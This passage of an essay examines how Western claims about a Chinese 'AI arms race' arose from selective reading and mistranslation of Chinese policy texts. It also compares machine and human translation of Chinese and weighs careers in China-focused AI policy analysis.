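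The framing may also have weakened Chinese advocates of caution. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan, and one Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it directly describes the effect. Chinese state media have also taken up the American debate. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported for the Global Times that Chinese experts wanted Washington to stop thinking in winner-takes-all terms. The Party owns that newspaper and has its own reasons for wanting American restrictions to end.

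The prophecy has not come true for AGI so far. After nine years of race talk and four years of chip controls, central planners have offered at most half a sentence about exploring paths to general AI. If China starts a crash programme, hawks will say they were right and critics will say the hawks caused it. The timing would help to decide between them. The critics would have support if the programme began soon after a new American restriction and officials cited that restriction, while a secret programme dating from 2017 would vindicate Altman.

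### How much misreading explains

The main promoters of the framing made different kinds of mistake, and some of them weren't mistakes of reading at all.

| Claim | Chinese text behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2017: China will "dominate" by 2030 | 2017 AI plan | Selective reading, plus a word of his own |
| Altman, from 2017: a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" | None named | No evidence; a commercial interest |
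| Lee, 2018: China will match or overtake America | None needed | Disputed inference |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021: China aims to surpass America | Chinese plans in general | Disputed inference |
| Helberg, 2024: "China is racing towards AGI" | None cited | No evidence |
| OpenAI, 2025: the Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Apparently the 2017 AI plan | Disputed inference; a commercial interest |

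Mistranslation explains very little of the "AI arms race" framing. The only wrong word that mattered much was "dominate", which was Schmidt's own word, used when a better text was available. Selective reading explains somewhat more, because quoting the 2030 goal without the weaknesses the Chinese government admitted made China look closer to victory than that government thought it was.

The "AI arms race" framing comes mostly from a disputed inference. The plan supports the claim that "China wants to be a leading AI power", but the much stronger claim that "China is racing us to a decisive weapon" rests mainly on beliefs about what AI will soon be able to do. Self-interest helps to explain why the stronger claim has been made so loudly and why it appears in arguments about copyright. A perfect translation in 2017 would have changed one verb in what Schmidt said, but it would not have changed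 what Altman and Helberg said, because neither of them was quoting anything.

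## What specialist translators and analysts do, and what machine translation changes

A better translation can't correct a claim that quotes no Chinese text, but translating is only part of a specialist's job. Much of the work is finding the right document, working out how much authority it has, and checking later whether anyone acted on it.

After the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, for example, two research centres in Washington separately translated the readout, and DigiChina asked a panel of specialists what it meant.

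### Finding a document and judging its status

The readout was easy to find because Xinhua published it on 26 April 2025, the day after the session. Other documents are harder to find. Jeffrey Ding started the newsletter ChinAI after finding a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a think tank under the industry ministry. He explained in the McKinsey Global Institute podcast *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding* that he began emailing translated chapters to colleagues because few Western analysts had worked through such texts.

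He has since turned the search into a routine. For ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, in mid-2026, he scanned his usual sources, picked ten articles from roughly the past week, and asked readers to vote on which one he should translate in full. He noted under each article who had published it. One article was a safety test of AI agents by the same ministry think tank, and another was an essay from *Beijing Cultural Review*, a journal of political thought. He admitted he hadn't followed a third source closely. These one-line notes matter because a ministry's think tank may be previewing a rule, while a technology blog is usually guessing at one.

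CSET begins by describing the readout as a state media summary of a session at which Xi spoke, so most of what readers quote as Xi's words is Xinhua's paraphrase. The session was routine, but its subject was unusual. According to the translator's notes, the Politburo holds a study session about every six weeks and had held only one on AI before, in October 2018. CSET also links to an archived copy of the Chinese text in case Xinhua changes or removes the page.

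The choice of lecturer is also evidence. Zheng Nanning, of Xi'an Jiaotong University, works on computer vision and pattern recognition. Helen Toner of CSET, drawing on a point made by Concordia AI, called him an "old-school" researcher and took his selection as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the latest developments.

### Two translations of one readout

Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, completed an English version on 28 April. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, published the other version, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, with the Chinese under each English paragraph, so anyone with some Chinese can check the translation. Murphy's version gives the Chinese only for a few difficult terms, in brackets.

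| Chinese | CSET | CSIS | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 赢得优势 | "win superiority" | "gain an advantage" | Gain an advantage |
| 产业体系完备 | "its industrial system is matchless" | "a complete industrial system" | China makes nearly everything |
| 完善顶层设计 | "completed top-level design" | "improved top-level design" | Improved central planning |
| 做好科技金融文章 | "do a good job of writing S&T financing documents" | "improve technology finance design" | Finance technology well |
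| 自主可控 | "autonomously controllable" | "autonomous, controllable" | Free of foreign dependence and under China's control |
| 新型举国体制 | "new structure for leveraging national capabilities" | "new national system" | New whole-of-nation system |

完备 means "complete", so "matchless" is a mistranslation, and it makes Xi sound boastful. The line about "financing documents" is also mistranslated. 文章 means "article" or "essay", but 做好文章 is an idiom for doing good work on something. In October 2023 the Party leadership had listed technology finance as the first of five such "articles" for the financial sector. A translator who compares a new text with earlier ones has a good chance of catching this.

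CSET's most serious error is omitting Xi's admission that China still has "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and key core technologies. In the Chinese text that CSIS prints, this admission comes before he says the country must face up to the gaps. Without it, CSET's "We must face disparities head-on" could easily be about inequality. The omission was probably a slip, though Xinhua may have published more than one version of the text. Together with "superiority" and "matchless", it makes China sound more confident than it does in the Chinese. Several accounts of the 2017 AI plan had also left out China's admitted weaknesses.

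CSIS translated the readout better than it summarised it. According to its list of takeaways, Xi said that "the party" should work quickly to establish a global set of standards. In the readout, Xi wants 各方 ("all parties", meaning all countries and groups involved) to agree on a framework with broad support. Whoever wrote the summary may have confused the two meanings of "party". CSET's translation omits 具有广泛共识 ("with broad consensus"), the phrase that calls for broad support.

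Many readers read only the summaries. CSET's covers superiority, chips and software, scientific research and risk. CSIS's takeaways cover government support, education, regulation and international cooperation, but not chips. Neither covers the orientation towards applications, which Xinhua put in the headline. A congressional aide who read only CSET's summary would probably think about competition, and one who read only CSIS's would probably think about governance, although both would have relied on serious specialists.

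Some terms need a note whichever English words the translator picks. "Autonomously controllable" AI sounds like AI that controls itself. Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor, explained in a note to the forum that 自主 here means independent of problematic foreign suppliers or interference, and that DigiChina usually translates it as "independent" or "indigenous". He also pointed out that the phrase the forum translated as "safe, reliable, and controllable" was "secure, reliable, and controllable" in DigiChina's 2018 translation. He didn't call either version wrong, which is sensible given the trouble anquan had already caused in the 2017 translation.

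Specialists who translate one term carefully can still be careless with another. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a 2022 CSET report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, spends several pages on how to translate 通用人工智能. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they chose "general AI" because "AGI" ties the idea too closely to human intelligence. Yet their introduction describes the 2017 AI plan as aimed at making China "the world's leading AI power by 2030", which is stronger than anything in the plan's goal for that year.

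### Why the experts drew different lessons

In the DigiChina forum, Toner was struck by how consistent the readout was with earlier Party messages. She found no mention of generative AI, large language models, AGI or superintelligence. Paul Triolo read the same text as a bid for "AI supremacy" because of Xi's call to master high-end chips and basic software. He took this call as a direct response to American export controls and to a planned US rule that he expected to isolate China from AI development elsewhere.

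Toner and Triolo disagree less than they seem to. Her main claim is about the readout's wording, which anyone can check against the Chinese, while his is about motive and rests mostly on evidence from outside the readout. Both can be true, since a government may repeat old phrases because it has been competing for years. But Triolo's word "supremacy" is much stronger than 优势, "advantage".

The absence of AGI from Xinhua's report is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the report doesn't mention language models either, and Chinese regulators had been writing rules for those since 2023. Toner allowed for this, suggesting that the leaders might not want to put newer issues at the centre of a public message. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, a US think tank, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same omission. She thought Chinese policymakers tacitly favoured AGI, provided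 it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

Costigan's evidence was Xi's phrase "paradigm shift". She had found it used in three senses in a single *People's Daily* article from March 2025: for the limits of human wisdom, for upgrading traditional industries, and for the design of AI systems. This shows that the phrase is flexible, but not that Xi had the most ambitious sense in mind. In the readout, he applies it to scientific research.

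Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI made the most careful comparison with earlier texts. The phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" dated from the 2018 session. The call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response was new in that exact form, but officials had described similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan from February 2025. Only the word "unprecedented" was new in the leadership's descriptions of AI's risks. Wagner and Zhou concluded that Xi had put more emphasis on existing AI safety policy without changing its direction.

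Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, objected to treating China as a special case, arguing that governments everywhere were investing in AI under similar economic and political pressures. This is a useful warning for anyone who studies only one country, since a phrase that seems to reveal Chinese intentions may be one most governments were using in 2025.

### Checking words against actions, and passing them on

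Nineteen months later, some of these readings are easier to judge. AI Plus fits Xi's call for a focus on applications, the new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law fits his call for faster lawmaking, and Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports fit the passage on self-reliance. Kristy Loke's emphasis on adoption has held up well. So has Triolo's point about chips, though his word "supremacy" has not.

Spending is harder to check. Xinhua's report contains no budget, so an analyst would have to build an estimate like Acharya and Arnold's. Few people who quote a readout will do that much work, so analysts who have done it can be more useful than another translation.

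The last step is briefing people who may never read the document. Ding told *Asterisk* in 2023 that he had recently testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. To show that China might struggle to spread AI through its economy, he told the commissioners that about 100 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with about 400 in the United States. A figure like this is easy to remember but leaves out a lot, including how many such researchers each university has.

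### Who does the work

DigiChina began in 2017 at New America, a Washington think tank. Webster now runs it from Stanford University with contributors from other institutions. In the podcast interview *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix, 2025), he said that the project originally did a lot of plain translation of new Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data, with some explanation. It now publishes occasional in-depth reports on subjects such as moving data across borders.

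CSET opened in January 2019 to study technology and security for policymakers. Its researchers draw on translations, and Ding has praised the 30-page appendices of translated excerpts in their reports on Chinese AI. CSET shares a funder with Transformer. CSIS keeps its translations in an online library called Interpret: China. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, focuses on AI safety and publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

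ChinAI is much smaller. Ding began by emailing about ten friends and had around 8,500 readers after three years. The newsletter reached issue 365 in mid-2026, though he now calls it "(sometimes) weekly". Everyone gets the same content, and readers who can afford it pay something like a tip, which also helps pay outside contributors. In 2024 he told readers that paid subscriptions had hit "a bit of a lull".

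Ding started ChinAI because he thought the Chinese and English-speaking AI communities had an unequal understanding of each other. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) reports his argument that most Chinese researchers could read English and that nearly all major Western research was "immediately translated into Chinese", while the reverse was not true. His interviewer on the McKinsey podcast said, for example, that when the institute published something in English, a Chinese version would appear on the social network Weibo well before the institute had finished its own translation.

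Ding agreed that the gap existed but thought it was closing a little, and said that his work would no longer be needed once it had gone. That gives him an interest in saying the gap exists, but the claim is plausible because many more Chinese researchers read English than American researchers read Chinese. Fast translations can still be incomplete. Chinese bloggers summarised *AI 2027*, an American forecast of runaway AI, within a day of its release in 2025, but left out the politically sensitive parts.

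### Whether it has changed anything

It is hard to find a decision that changed because of a translation. Even the officials from CSET who worked on the 2022 chip controls seem to have acted more on their beliefs about AGI than on any Chinese document.

Ding's testimony is a discouraging case because the commission he had briefed later called for an AGI "Manhattan Project" in 2024. His figures were about spreading technology through the economy, so they didn't directly contradict the claim that China was racing towards AGI. They should still have made the commissioners more cautious about assuming that China was about to pull ahead.

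Specialists correct errors in public. In mid-2026 Ding wrote in ChinAI that it was misinformation that the latest models from DeepSeek and Zhipu had been trained entirely on Chinese chips, though he didn't name the outlets that had reported this. He directed readers to an article on LongCat-2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan, and presented the model as the first with a trillion parameters to be trained entirely on Chinese chips, using a cluster of 50,000. Such corrections help ChinAI's subscribers, but the people who repeated the mistake may never see them.

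Around 2021, Ding thought press coverage of Chinese AI had become much better, and he credited reporters who knew Chinese at outlets including Reuters, Quartz and Protocol. He also cited a CSET analysis showing that stories about AI competition had become a smaller share of the total. The improvement was fragile, since Protocol closed in 2022 and talk of a race later became common again. Specialists may also prevent mistakes that nobody hears about, such as when a reporter checks a translation and drops a false claim, but there is no good way to count these.

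### How well machines translate Chinese

Machines now translate ordinary Chinese news very well. *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* (Zhang, Beard and colleagues, 2026) compares the *Global Times*'s own English versions of its articles with translations by Google Translate, DeepSeek's model and two OpenAI models. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, all four systems averaged about 0.95. For an 18th-century novel, *A Dream of Red Mansions*, the averages fell to between 0.70 and 0.77.

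A translation can score 0.95 and still contain the kind of error that matters in policy. The measure compares whole passages, so changing "international" to "global" would barely affect the score. Chinese is also written without spaces between words, which can make a sentence ambiguous. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, 美国会不同意 can mean either "the US will not agree" or "the US Congress does not agree", depending on where the reader divides it. A translator needs the surrounding text to know which is meant.

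Machine translation handles legal and technical vocabulary less reliably than overall scores suggest. *HardMTBench*, a 2026 paper by Li, Zheng and colleagues at Tencent, tested 22 systems on 10,000 difficult Chinese-English sentence pairs from 12 fields, translating in both directions. Another language model scored the translations out of 100. Legal text averaged 92, but the systems translated only 59 per cent of legal terms as expected. Military text averaged 88, with 54 per cent of terms translated as expected.

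The test accepted only one approved translation of each legal term, so the 41 per cent marked wrong may include acceptable synonyms. The averages also include some very small models. From Chinese into English, the best general models scored close together across all fields, with GPT-5.5 at 91.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 90.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.2. Microsoft's conventional translation service scored 77.8, so a reader who chooses the wrong tool can get a worse translation than any of these models would produce.

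Long documents are harder to translate because the translator has to keep terms consistent over many pages. *DiscoX* (2025), from ByteDance and Peking University, used 200 expert texts, most of them several pages long. A professional translator scored 80.2 out of 100, GPT-5 76.7 and Google's older translation engine 37.1. On accuracy alone, the professional led GPT-5 by only about one point out of 60. The selection of texts also favoured the human, because the study kept only those on which two leading models had each made at least eight errors.

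The most relevant test used a political document, Premier Li Keqiang's 2023 Government Work Report. *A BLEU-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT's Chinese-to-English Translation* (He and Ghassemiazghandi) reports that three experienced translators graded ChatGPT's English version out of six. The average scores were 5.5 for fluency, 5.2 for grammar and 4.4 for cultural and ideological accuracy. Mistakes are more dangerous when the English is fluent, because a reader who doesn't know Chinese has no reason to suspect them.

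Some of the errors were minor. The graders wanted 党 translated as "the Communist Party of China" at first mention, not "the party", and they objected to "epidemic" where the official English has "Covid-19". Those are faults in a government's official translation, but they would mislead few analysts. A version that put the events of 2022 in the present tense was worse. He and Ghassemiazghandi also made a mistake in their instructions, telling ChatGPT that the Party holds its national congress every ten years, when it holds one every five.

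Tone is another weak point. Gao and Wang, in *A tale of two ‘contexts’*, compared GPT-4o with human interpreters on Chinese speeches to the United Nations, looking at pronouns, metaphors and modal verbs such as "must" and "should". Modal verbs are also a problem in the April 2025 readout, which uses 要 for nearly every instruction. CSET's version has "We must launch broad international cooperation", while CSIS's has "We should carry out" the same cooperation. Neither is a mistranslation, but CSIS's version sounds much less urgent.

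Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so today's error rates are probably lower. But strong models still make mistakes that a bilingual person would notice at once. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages that most leading systems got wrong. One is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both translated "nurses" with a Czech word for female nurses. The collection was built from failures, so it can't show how often they happen.

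Human translators make mistakes too. A language model would probably catch slips like CSET's missing sentence and DigiChina's "data" for "mathematics" in the 2017 AI plan if asked to compare the Chinese and the English line by line. Machine translation could also give a reporter a decent version of that plan within minutes, whereas DigiChina's took twelve days.

### What is left for people

Webster told Hendrix in August 2025 that translation had become "a little less important" to DigiChina in recent years. He didn't give a reason. Machine translation is the obvious explanation, but CSET and CSIS now also translate documents that only DigiChina might once have translated.

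Elsewhere in that interview, Webster did work that is harder to hand over to a translation program. China's foreign ministry had just released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. He judged that it committed China to nothing specific, noted that no other government had signed on, and recognised much of its language from earlier Chinese initiatives on cybersecurity and data. But he was surprised that the ministry proposed "multi-stakeholder" governance, which gives companies and other groups a role, because China has traditionally wanted governments alone to run the internet. Any good translation would include the term, but only someone who knew the earlier documents would see that it was unusual.

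Language models can do some of this work. A model with access to old documents could search for a phrase like "multi-stakeholder" much faster than Webster could. Hannas and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the United States build a "watchboard" to monitor Chinese AI research continuously, and models that read Chinese cheaply make that more practical. But someone still has to ask the right question and notice when an answer is misleading, as Chang and colleagues' count of policy "expansions" could be.

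Specialists can also tell a model what to look for. Zouhar and colleagues attached a rule to each of their examples, such as that the Czech word for "nurse" must not be feminine. They argue that a model can often find an error when a rule describes it, even if the model couldn't have avoided making that error. For the 2017 AI plan, useful rules would require a translation to keep "some" in the 2025 goal and "generally" in the 2030 one. Writing these rules takes someone who knows which words people will argue about, though a model may eventually be able to do it.

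This raises the standard for beginners. Jiang Yajun, a translation scholar and adviser to the Chinese government, said in 2025 that spotting errors in AI translations and giving precise instructions to fix them now requires more education (Zhao, 2025, *AI translation errors highlight need for higher education reform*). In a 2024 example from ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, a translator asked Google Translate and ChatGPT to put into Chinese a sentence saying there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later. Both translations implied that there was some real evidence, whereas a scientist would mean that there was too little to support the claim. The Chinese read smoothly, so only someone who knew how academics use the phrase would have noticed the error. Current models may well translate it correctly.

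Better translation doesn't solve the problem of access. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut off many foreign universities from parts of its collection, including dissertations and conference papers. Much Chinese discussion takes place inside apps that outside search engines can't index. A specialist with a Chinese account, a university contact or an old download may be able to read documents that a language model run outside China can't access.

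Analysts also learn from attending events in person. At the Shanghai conference where the governance plan was released, Webster heard from a couple of people that the government had been more involved in organising the event than in earlier years. He also saw how much of the discussion was about manufacturing and power systems. But he couldn't get into the opening session, where Premier Li Qiang spoke.

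The April 2025 study session was even more closed. Xinhua reported that Zheng Nanning made recommendations to the Politburo and that its members discussed them, but not what he recommended or what they said. Finding out would take a source in Beijing, who would run a serious risk by talking to a foreigner.

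## The case for and against making this a career

Even with software, the field still needs people who understand Chinese AI policy, but it may not need many. Whether one more person should join depends on how much harm misreadings do, whether anyone would act on a correction, and who else could make it.

### What one career adviser recommends

80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that judges careers by how much good they might do, cautiously endorses this path in *China-related AI safety and governance*. It rates the path "sometimes recommended", meaning that it will be the best choice for some people who suit it especially well. It describes the research behind the rating as a "shallow investigation".

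Besides translation, this career includes safety research at Chinese companies and universities, policy work at AI companies, and analysis at think tanks, mostly to help China and the West coordinate on AI risks. Correcting misreadings won't always serve that aim. Someone who wants the two sides to cooperate has a motive to prefer reassuring readings, and three reassuring accounts of the 2017 AI plan left out its passage on international competition. A good specialist would correct those accounts too, even if it made cooperation look harder.

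80,000 Hours guesses that around 100 people were working full-time on China-Western coordination on AI as of 2021. It reasons that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance, and that less than a tenth of them worked on coordination with China. Both figures are upper limits, so 100 is a maximum. In the only head count it cites, three of 60 staff at two organisations worked on China, which would point to a total of 50 or fewer. The guess is also five years old, although other parts of the review cover events from 2025.

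Four conditions must hold for someone on this path to make a large difference. They must be in a position to influence key decisions at the right time, and they must have the judgement and knowledge to improve those decisions. AI must turn out to have major benefits or dangers. The coordination problem must be solvable, but not so easy that it would be solved anyway. 80,000 Hours thinks it somewhat unlikely that all four will hold, and so expects the median person to have little impact. It still recommends the path, because the impact could be very large if they do hold and because knowledge of China is useful in many other jobs.

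80,000 Hours warns that "it could be hard to find full-time roles" in translation that allow someone to specialise in AI safety and governance, and suggests looking at contract work too.

An older guide, 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, is more encouraging. It dates from February 2018, with an update in December 2023, and rates the path "recommended" after a "medium-depth investigation". It covers pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming as well as AI. At that time 80,000 Hours wanted at least ten people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to have spent three years or more studying these topics or living in China. About four of the ten would work on AI. It thought 30 or more people could reasonably try the path.

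The two reviews cover different ranges of jobs, so the lower rating for AI work isn't clearly a downgrade. The estimate of 100 people in 2021 also doesn't show that the field had filled up, because the 2018 target included only members of one movement.

The 2018 guide contains a misreading of its own. Its first sentence states that China has "unveiled a plan to become the world leader in artificial intelligence", a stronger claim than the State Council made. The guide then correctly describes the $150 billion figure as the size of an industry. 80,000 Hours was trying to recruit people who understood China, and a full English translation of the plan had already been public for six months.

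### From misreading to a career

The argument for a career correcting misreadings rests on five premises:

1. Errors about Chinese AI policy are common.
2. They affect large decisions.
3. A specialist would catch them.
4. Decision-makers would listen.
5. Nobody else would do the work.

Errors are easy to find, but that doesn't show how common they are, because people write about misreadings and ignore the accurate sentences around them. Selective reading does seem common. Several prominent accounts of the 2017 AI plan, both alarming and reassuring, left out passages that would have weakened their case. Mistranslations that change a policy's meaning seem much rarer.

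There is less evidence that errors affect large decisions. The officials behind the 2022 chip controls had good access to translations, and the people who made the loudest claims about a Chinese AGI programme didn't quote any Chinese text. A misreading could do more damage in future, for example if American and Chinese negotiators signed an agreement on anquan and each side had a different danger in mind. That risk is a reason to have a specialist at the negotiations, but it doesn't show that past errors changed much.

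Specialists are good at catching errors of wording and status. The cryptographer Wei Dai corrected DigiChina's use of "security" within weeks of the translation. 80,000 Hours gives an example of translation from English into Chinese. Supporters of effective altruism first translated the term directly as 有效利他主义, but the word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded foreign and like a political ideology. They wouldn't have found these connotations in a dictionary. Specialists also make mistakes, such as the sentence CSET left out of the April 2025 readout, and their mistakes can spread further because readers trust them.

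Decision-makers have a poor record of listening to specialists. Eric Schmidt misread China's 2017 AI plan even though a good translation was available, and Jeffrey Ding's testimony didn't stop a congressional commission from calling for an AGI "Manhattan Project". The best counterexample is the intelligence officials who checked a story Sam Altman reportedly told about a Chinese AGI project and rejected it. Checking such claims was presumably part of their job, and they did it before the government had committed any money.

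Whether somebody else would do the work depends on the document. One more translation of the April 2025 readout would have added little. Somebody else is much less likely to translate a provincial subsidy notice or a draft technical standard, even though such documents often determine what companies do.

### An illustrative calculation

Multiplying rough probabilities for the five premises shows how they combine. *Every number in this calculation is invented.* Suppose a specialist checks 25 important claims about Chinese AI policy a year for 20 years, or 500 in all. The last column shows how many decisions are changed over the whole career when one probability moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their central guesses.

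| Probability that | Central guess | Low to high | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim contains a serious error | 0.30 | 0.20–0.50 | 0.24–0.60 |
| The error would affect a large decision | 0.20 | 0.10–0.40 | 0.18–0.72 |
| The specialist catches it | 0.80 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.27–0.41 |
| The decision-maker listens | 0.05 | 0.01–0.25 | 0.07–1.80 |
| Nobody else would have corrected it | 0.30 | 0.10–0.60 | 0.12–0.72 |

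The central guesses multiply to 0.00072, so about one check in 1,400 changes a decision. Over 500 checks, a specialist would change 0.36 decisions on average. If the checks are independent, the specialist has about a 70 per cent chance of never changing a decision. This is the pattern 80,000 Hours expects, in which the typical person achieves little and a few people account for most of the benefit.

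Doubling any one of the probabilities doubles the answer, but some could plausibly change much more than others. A specialist who goes from catching 80 per cent of errors to catching 90 per cent increases their effect by only an eighth. Moving from an audience that listens 5 per cent of the time to one that listens 25 per cent of the time multiplies their effect by five, and the chance of never changing a decision falls to about 16 per cent. For someone choosing between jobs, the audience therefore matters more than another year of studying Chinese.

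The central guess for listening is so low mainly because an early translation didn't prevent prominent errors in 2017. But Schmidt and others might have argued for the same policies even after reading every word, in which case the errors hardly mattered. If so, the chance that an error affects a large decision would be perhaps 0.01 instead of 0.20. The specialist would then change 0.018 decisions in a career, or 0.09 with the best audience in the table.

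Simple multiplication probably gives too high an answer, because an official already committed to a conclusion is more likely both to misread a document and to ignore a correction. The errors that matter most may therefore be the hardest to fix. The calculation also counts decisions without accounting for how important they are or whether the specialist's advice improved them.

### Objections and replies

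Two specialists may give a decision-maker different answers, as the dispute over AGI shows, but they often agree on what the text says. An official who knows that a claim about Chinese intentions is disputed is better off than one who thinks the Chinese government has announced it. Employers shouldn't expect much more, because specialists can rule out bad readings more easily than they can determine what Chinese leaders want.

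Corrections may also leave a company's incentives unchanged. A company that wants looser copyright rules can drop a bad quotation and go on citing China, and a translator can do little about that. But the people who hear the claim may not share the company's interest. The intelligence officials who heard Altman's story gained nothing by believing it. Corrections are therefore more useful to the people companies lobby than to the companies.

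Software now produces a good first-draft translation of most documents, which is bad news for anyone whose only skill is translating. People are still needed to choose the right documents and judge their authority, but that doesn't show that the field needs more people. If software lets one specialist cover five times as many documents, a few specialists could do work that once needed a whole department.

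A few shared translations might also serve everyone, because once DigiChina has translated a plan, a thousand more people can read it at almost no extra cost. This is probably the best objection to adding many new *translators*, though a second translation can expose mistakes in the first, as CSIS's did with CSET's. Advice is harder to share, because a trade official and a safety researcher need different things explained and both will have follow-up questions.

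### Who is training and who is hiring

Very few Americans now study in China. The number peaked at nearly 15,000 in 2011/12, according to The PIE News' *US to face "critical shortage" of expertise on China* (2026). Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026), part of an annual count of students abroad, records 11,639 in 2018/19, 211 in 2021/22 and 1,749 in 2023/24. *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), by a working group at the US-China Education Trust, reports that most of those who still go are on short undergraduate programmes. The group expects a critical shortage of specialists with experience of China within a decade, as the current ones retire.

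Childs (2026) reports in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* that American students are still going abroad, with 313,824 doing so in 2024/25 and a record number in Taiwan. Someone who learns Chinese in Taipei or grew up speaking it at home can read a State Council notice. USCET accepts that study in Taiwan is valuable but argues that it can't replace first-hand knowledge of China. This argument is more convincing about judging how officials behave than about reading what they publish.

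Scholarships have become harder to find too. 80,000 Hours mentions the US government's Boren Awards, which list China as a preferred destination. But USCET says the Boren Awards, Fulbright fellowships and the State Department's Critical Language Scholarships all remain suspended or closed for study in mainland China.

Federal money for language teaching in the United States has been erratic. In September 2025 the U.S. Department of Education stopped university grants as "inconsistent with Administration priorities". *Funding for International Education Terminated*, from NAICU, an association of private universities, reports that the department moved the money, $86 million, to historically Black colleges and universities. According to a letter from the Office of Congressman Beyer, the losses came to roughly 350 grants, including more than 1,500 language and area-studies fellowships.

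For 2026 the White House requested no money for international education, but Congress provided $80.7 million, according to NAFSA's *Fiscal Year 2026 International Education Appropriations Request*. The government is using it for two new programmes, according to NAICU's *ED and State Departments to Award $80 Million in International Education Grants*. The larger has $70 million for centres that teach strategically important languages and study important regions. At $1.2–1.4 million each, that would pay for 50 to 58 centres over four years. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill for 2027 that would eliminate key language programmes, according to JNCL-NCLIS's *House Appropriators Vote Out Education Spending Bill With Deep Cuts*. These sums cover many languages, so they are a poor guide to how many people will learn Chinese.

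Rosie Levine, who runs USCET, told The PIE News that the government "can't hire enough" Americans with first-hand experience of China. The working group, which consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, heard much the same from agencies. USCET promotes educational exchange and so has an interest in finding a shortage, but its account is plausible given how few American students have gone to China. USCET doesn't give a number of vacancies or show how many of the jobs involve AI.

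Demand from think tanks is harder to judge because there seems to be no public count of their vacancies in this field. 80,000 Hours names five that employ analysts of Chinese AI or do related work: Carnegie, CSET, the Center for a New American Security, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Brookings. 80,000 Hours is unsure how many full-time China specialists the research groups focused on long-term risks can hire. The market for translation alone looks weak, since DigiChina now does less of it and Ding's newsletter has had trouble attracting paid subscribers.

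Applicants should also ask early about security clearance, since close ties to China can complicate it. They should ask just as early about the risks of working with Chinese institutions, including US trade restrictions, Chinese exit bans and approaches from intelligence agents.

Each new China specialist becomes more valuable as the supply shrinks, because it is less likely that somebody else would do the work. But the shortage doesn't create an audience for that work or paid jobs doing it.

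### Other ways to prevent the same errors

A dedicated career is one of several ways to prevent these errors, and some of the others are cheaper.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated specialists | They follow one field for years and notice what is new | They need an audience and a salary |
| Trained generalists | They can catch errors before publishing or briefing | They can't check a disputed Chinese word |
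| Public translations | Everyone can use them | People can ignore them, as in 2017 |
| Readers of Chinese inside government | They can check a claim before a decision | The public may never see their work |

Training generalists is the most underrated of these, because people could have caught many well-known errors without knowing Chinese. Anyone with DigiChina's translation could have restored Schmidt's missing "some" or corrected the Caixin headline that moved the target date for world leadership up to 2025. A reporter or congressional aide could learn in a day to ask who issued a document, whether a later version exists, and what the surrounding passages say. Those questions wouldn't have exposed DigiChina's "security" or CSET's missing sentence, so the harder cases still need someone who reads Chinese.

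US intelligence agencies gave the public a daily selection of translated foreign news from 1974 until the CIA stopped this at the end of 2013, according to FAS's *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports*. According to *Baldwin and Gallagher push to create program to boost research into China*, from Senator Baldwin's office, the only organisations with significant funding for such work are now inside the intelligence agencies, and their products don't reach most policymakers or the public.

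Members of Congress have tried to revive the service. A 2021 bill proposed spending $80 million a year on a public translation centre focused on China, according to The Business Standard's *US congressmen reach back into Cold War armory to respond to China*. That is about as much as Congress gave all international education and foreign language programmes for 2026. The National Interest's *To Rescue China Policy, Knock Down Language Barriers* reports that the bill made no progress. The Office of Congressman Castro (2024) announced another version in April 2024, which would also have trained analysts and linguists. AGORA's *Open Translation Center Act* (2024) lists that version as defunct.

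The 2024 centre would have used AI to translate, and language models have improved a lot since then, so a new one could probably operate on far less than $80 million. Sharing the government's existing translations would cost even less. Axios' *First look* (2023) describes a bill to give Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and other offices access to existing translations of Chinese speeches and procurement documents. Public translations would also help newspapers and foreign governments, but the 2017 case suggests that many people who need them won't look.

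Hiring people who read Chinese into government is the most direct way to get policymakers to listen to them. A colleague who can check a quotation before a memo goes out doesn't have to compete for attention with a chief executive at a conference. Working in government doesn't guarantee being listened to, as the chip controls show, but it is probably where someone who already reads Chinese can be most useful, if they can get the job.

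These options also depend on each other. Generalists need public translations to check their readings against, and at least a few specialists are needed to produce those translations and settle the difficult words. But the number of specialists needed may be dozens rather than thousands.

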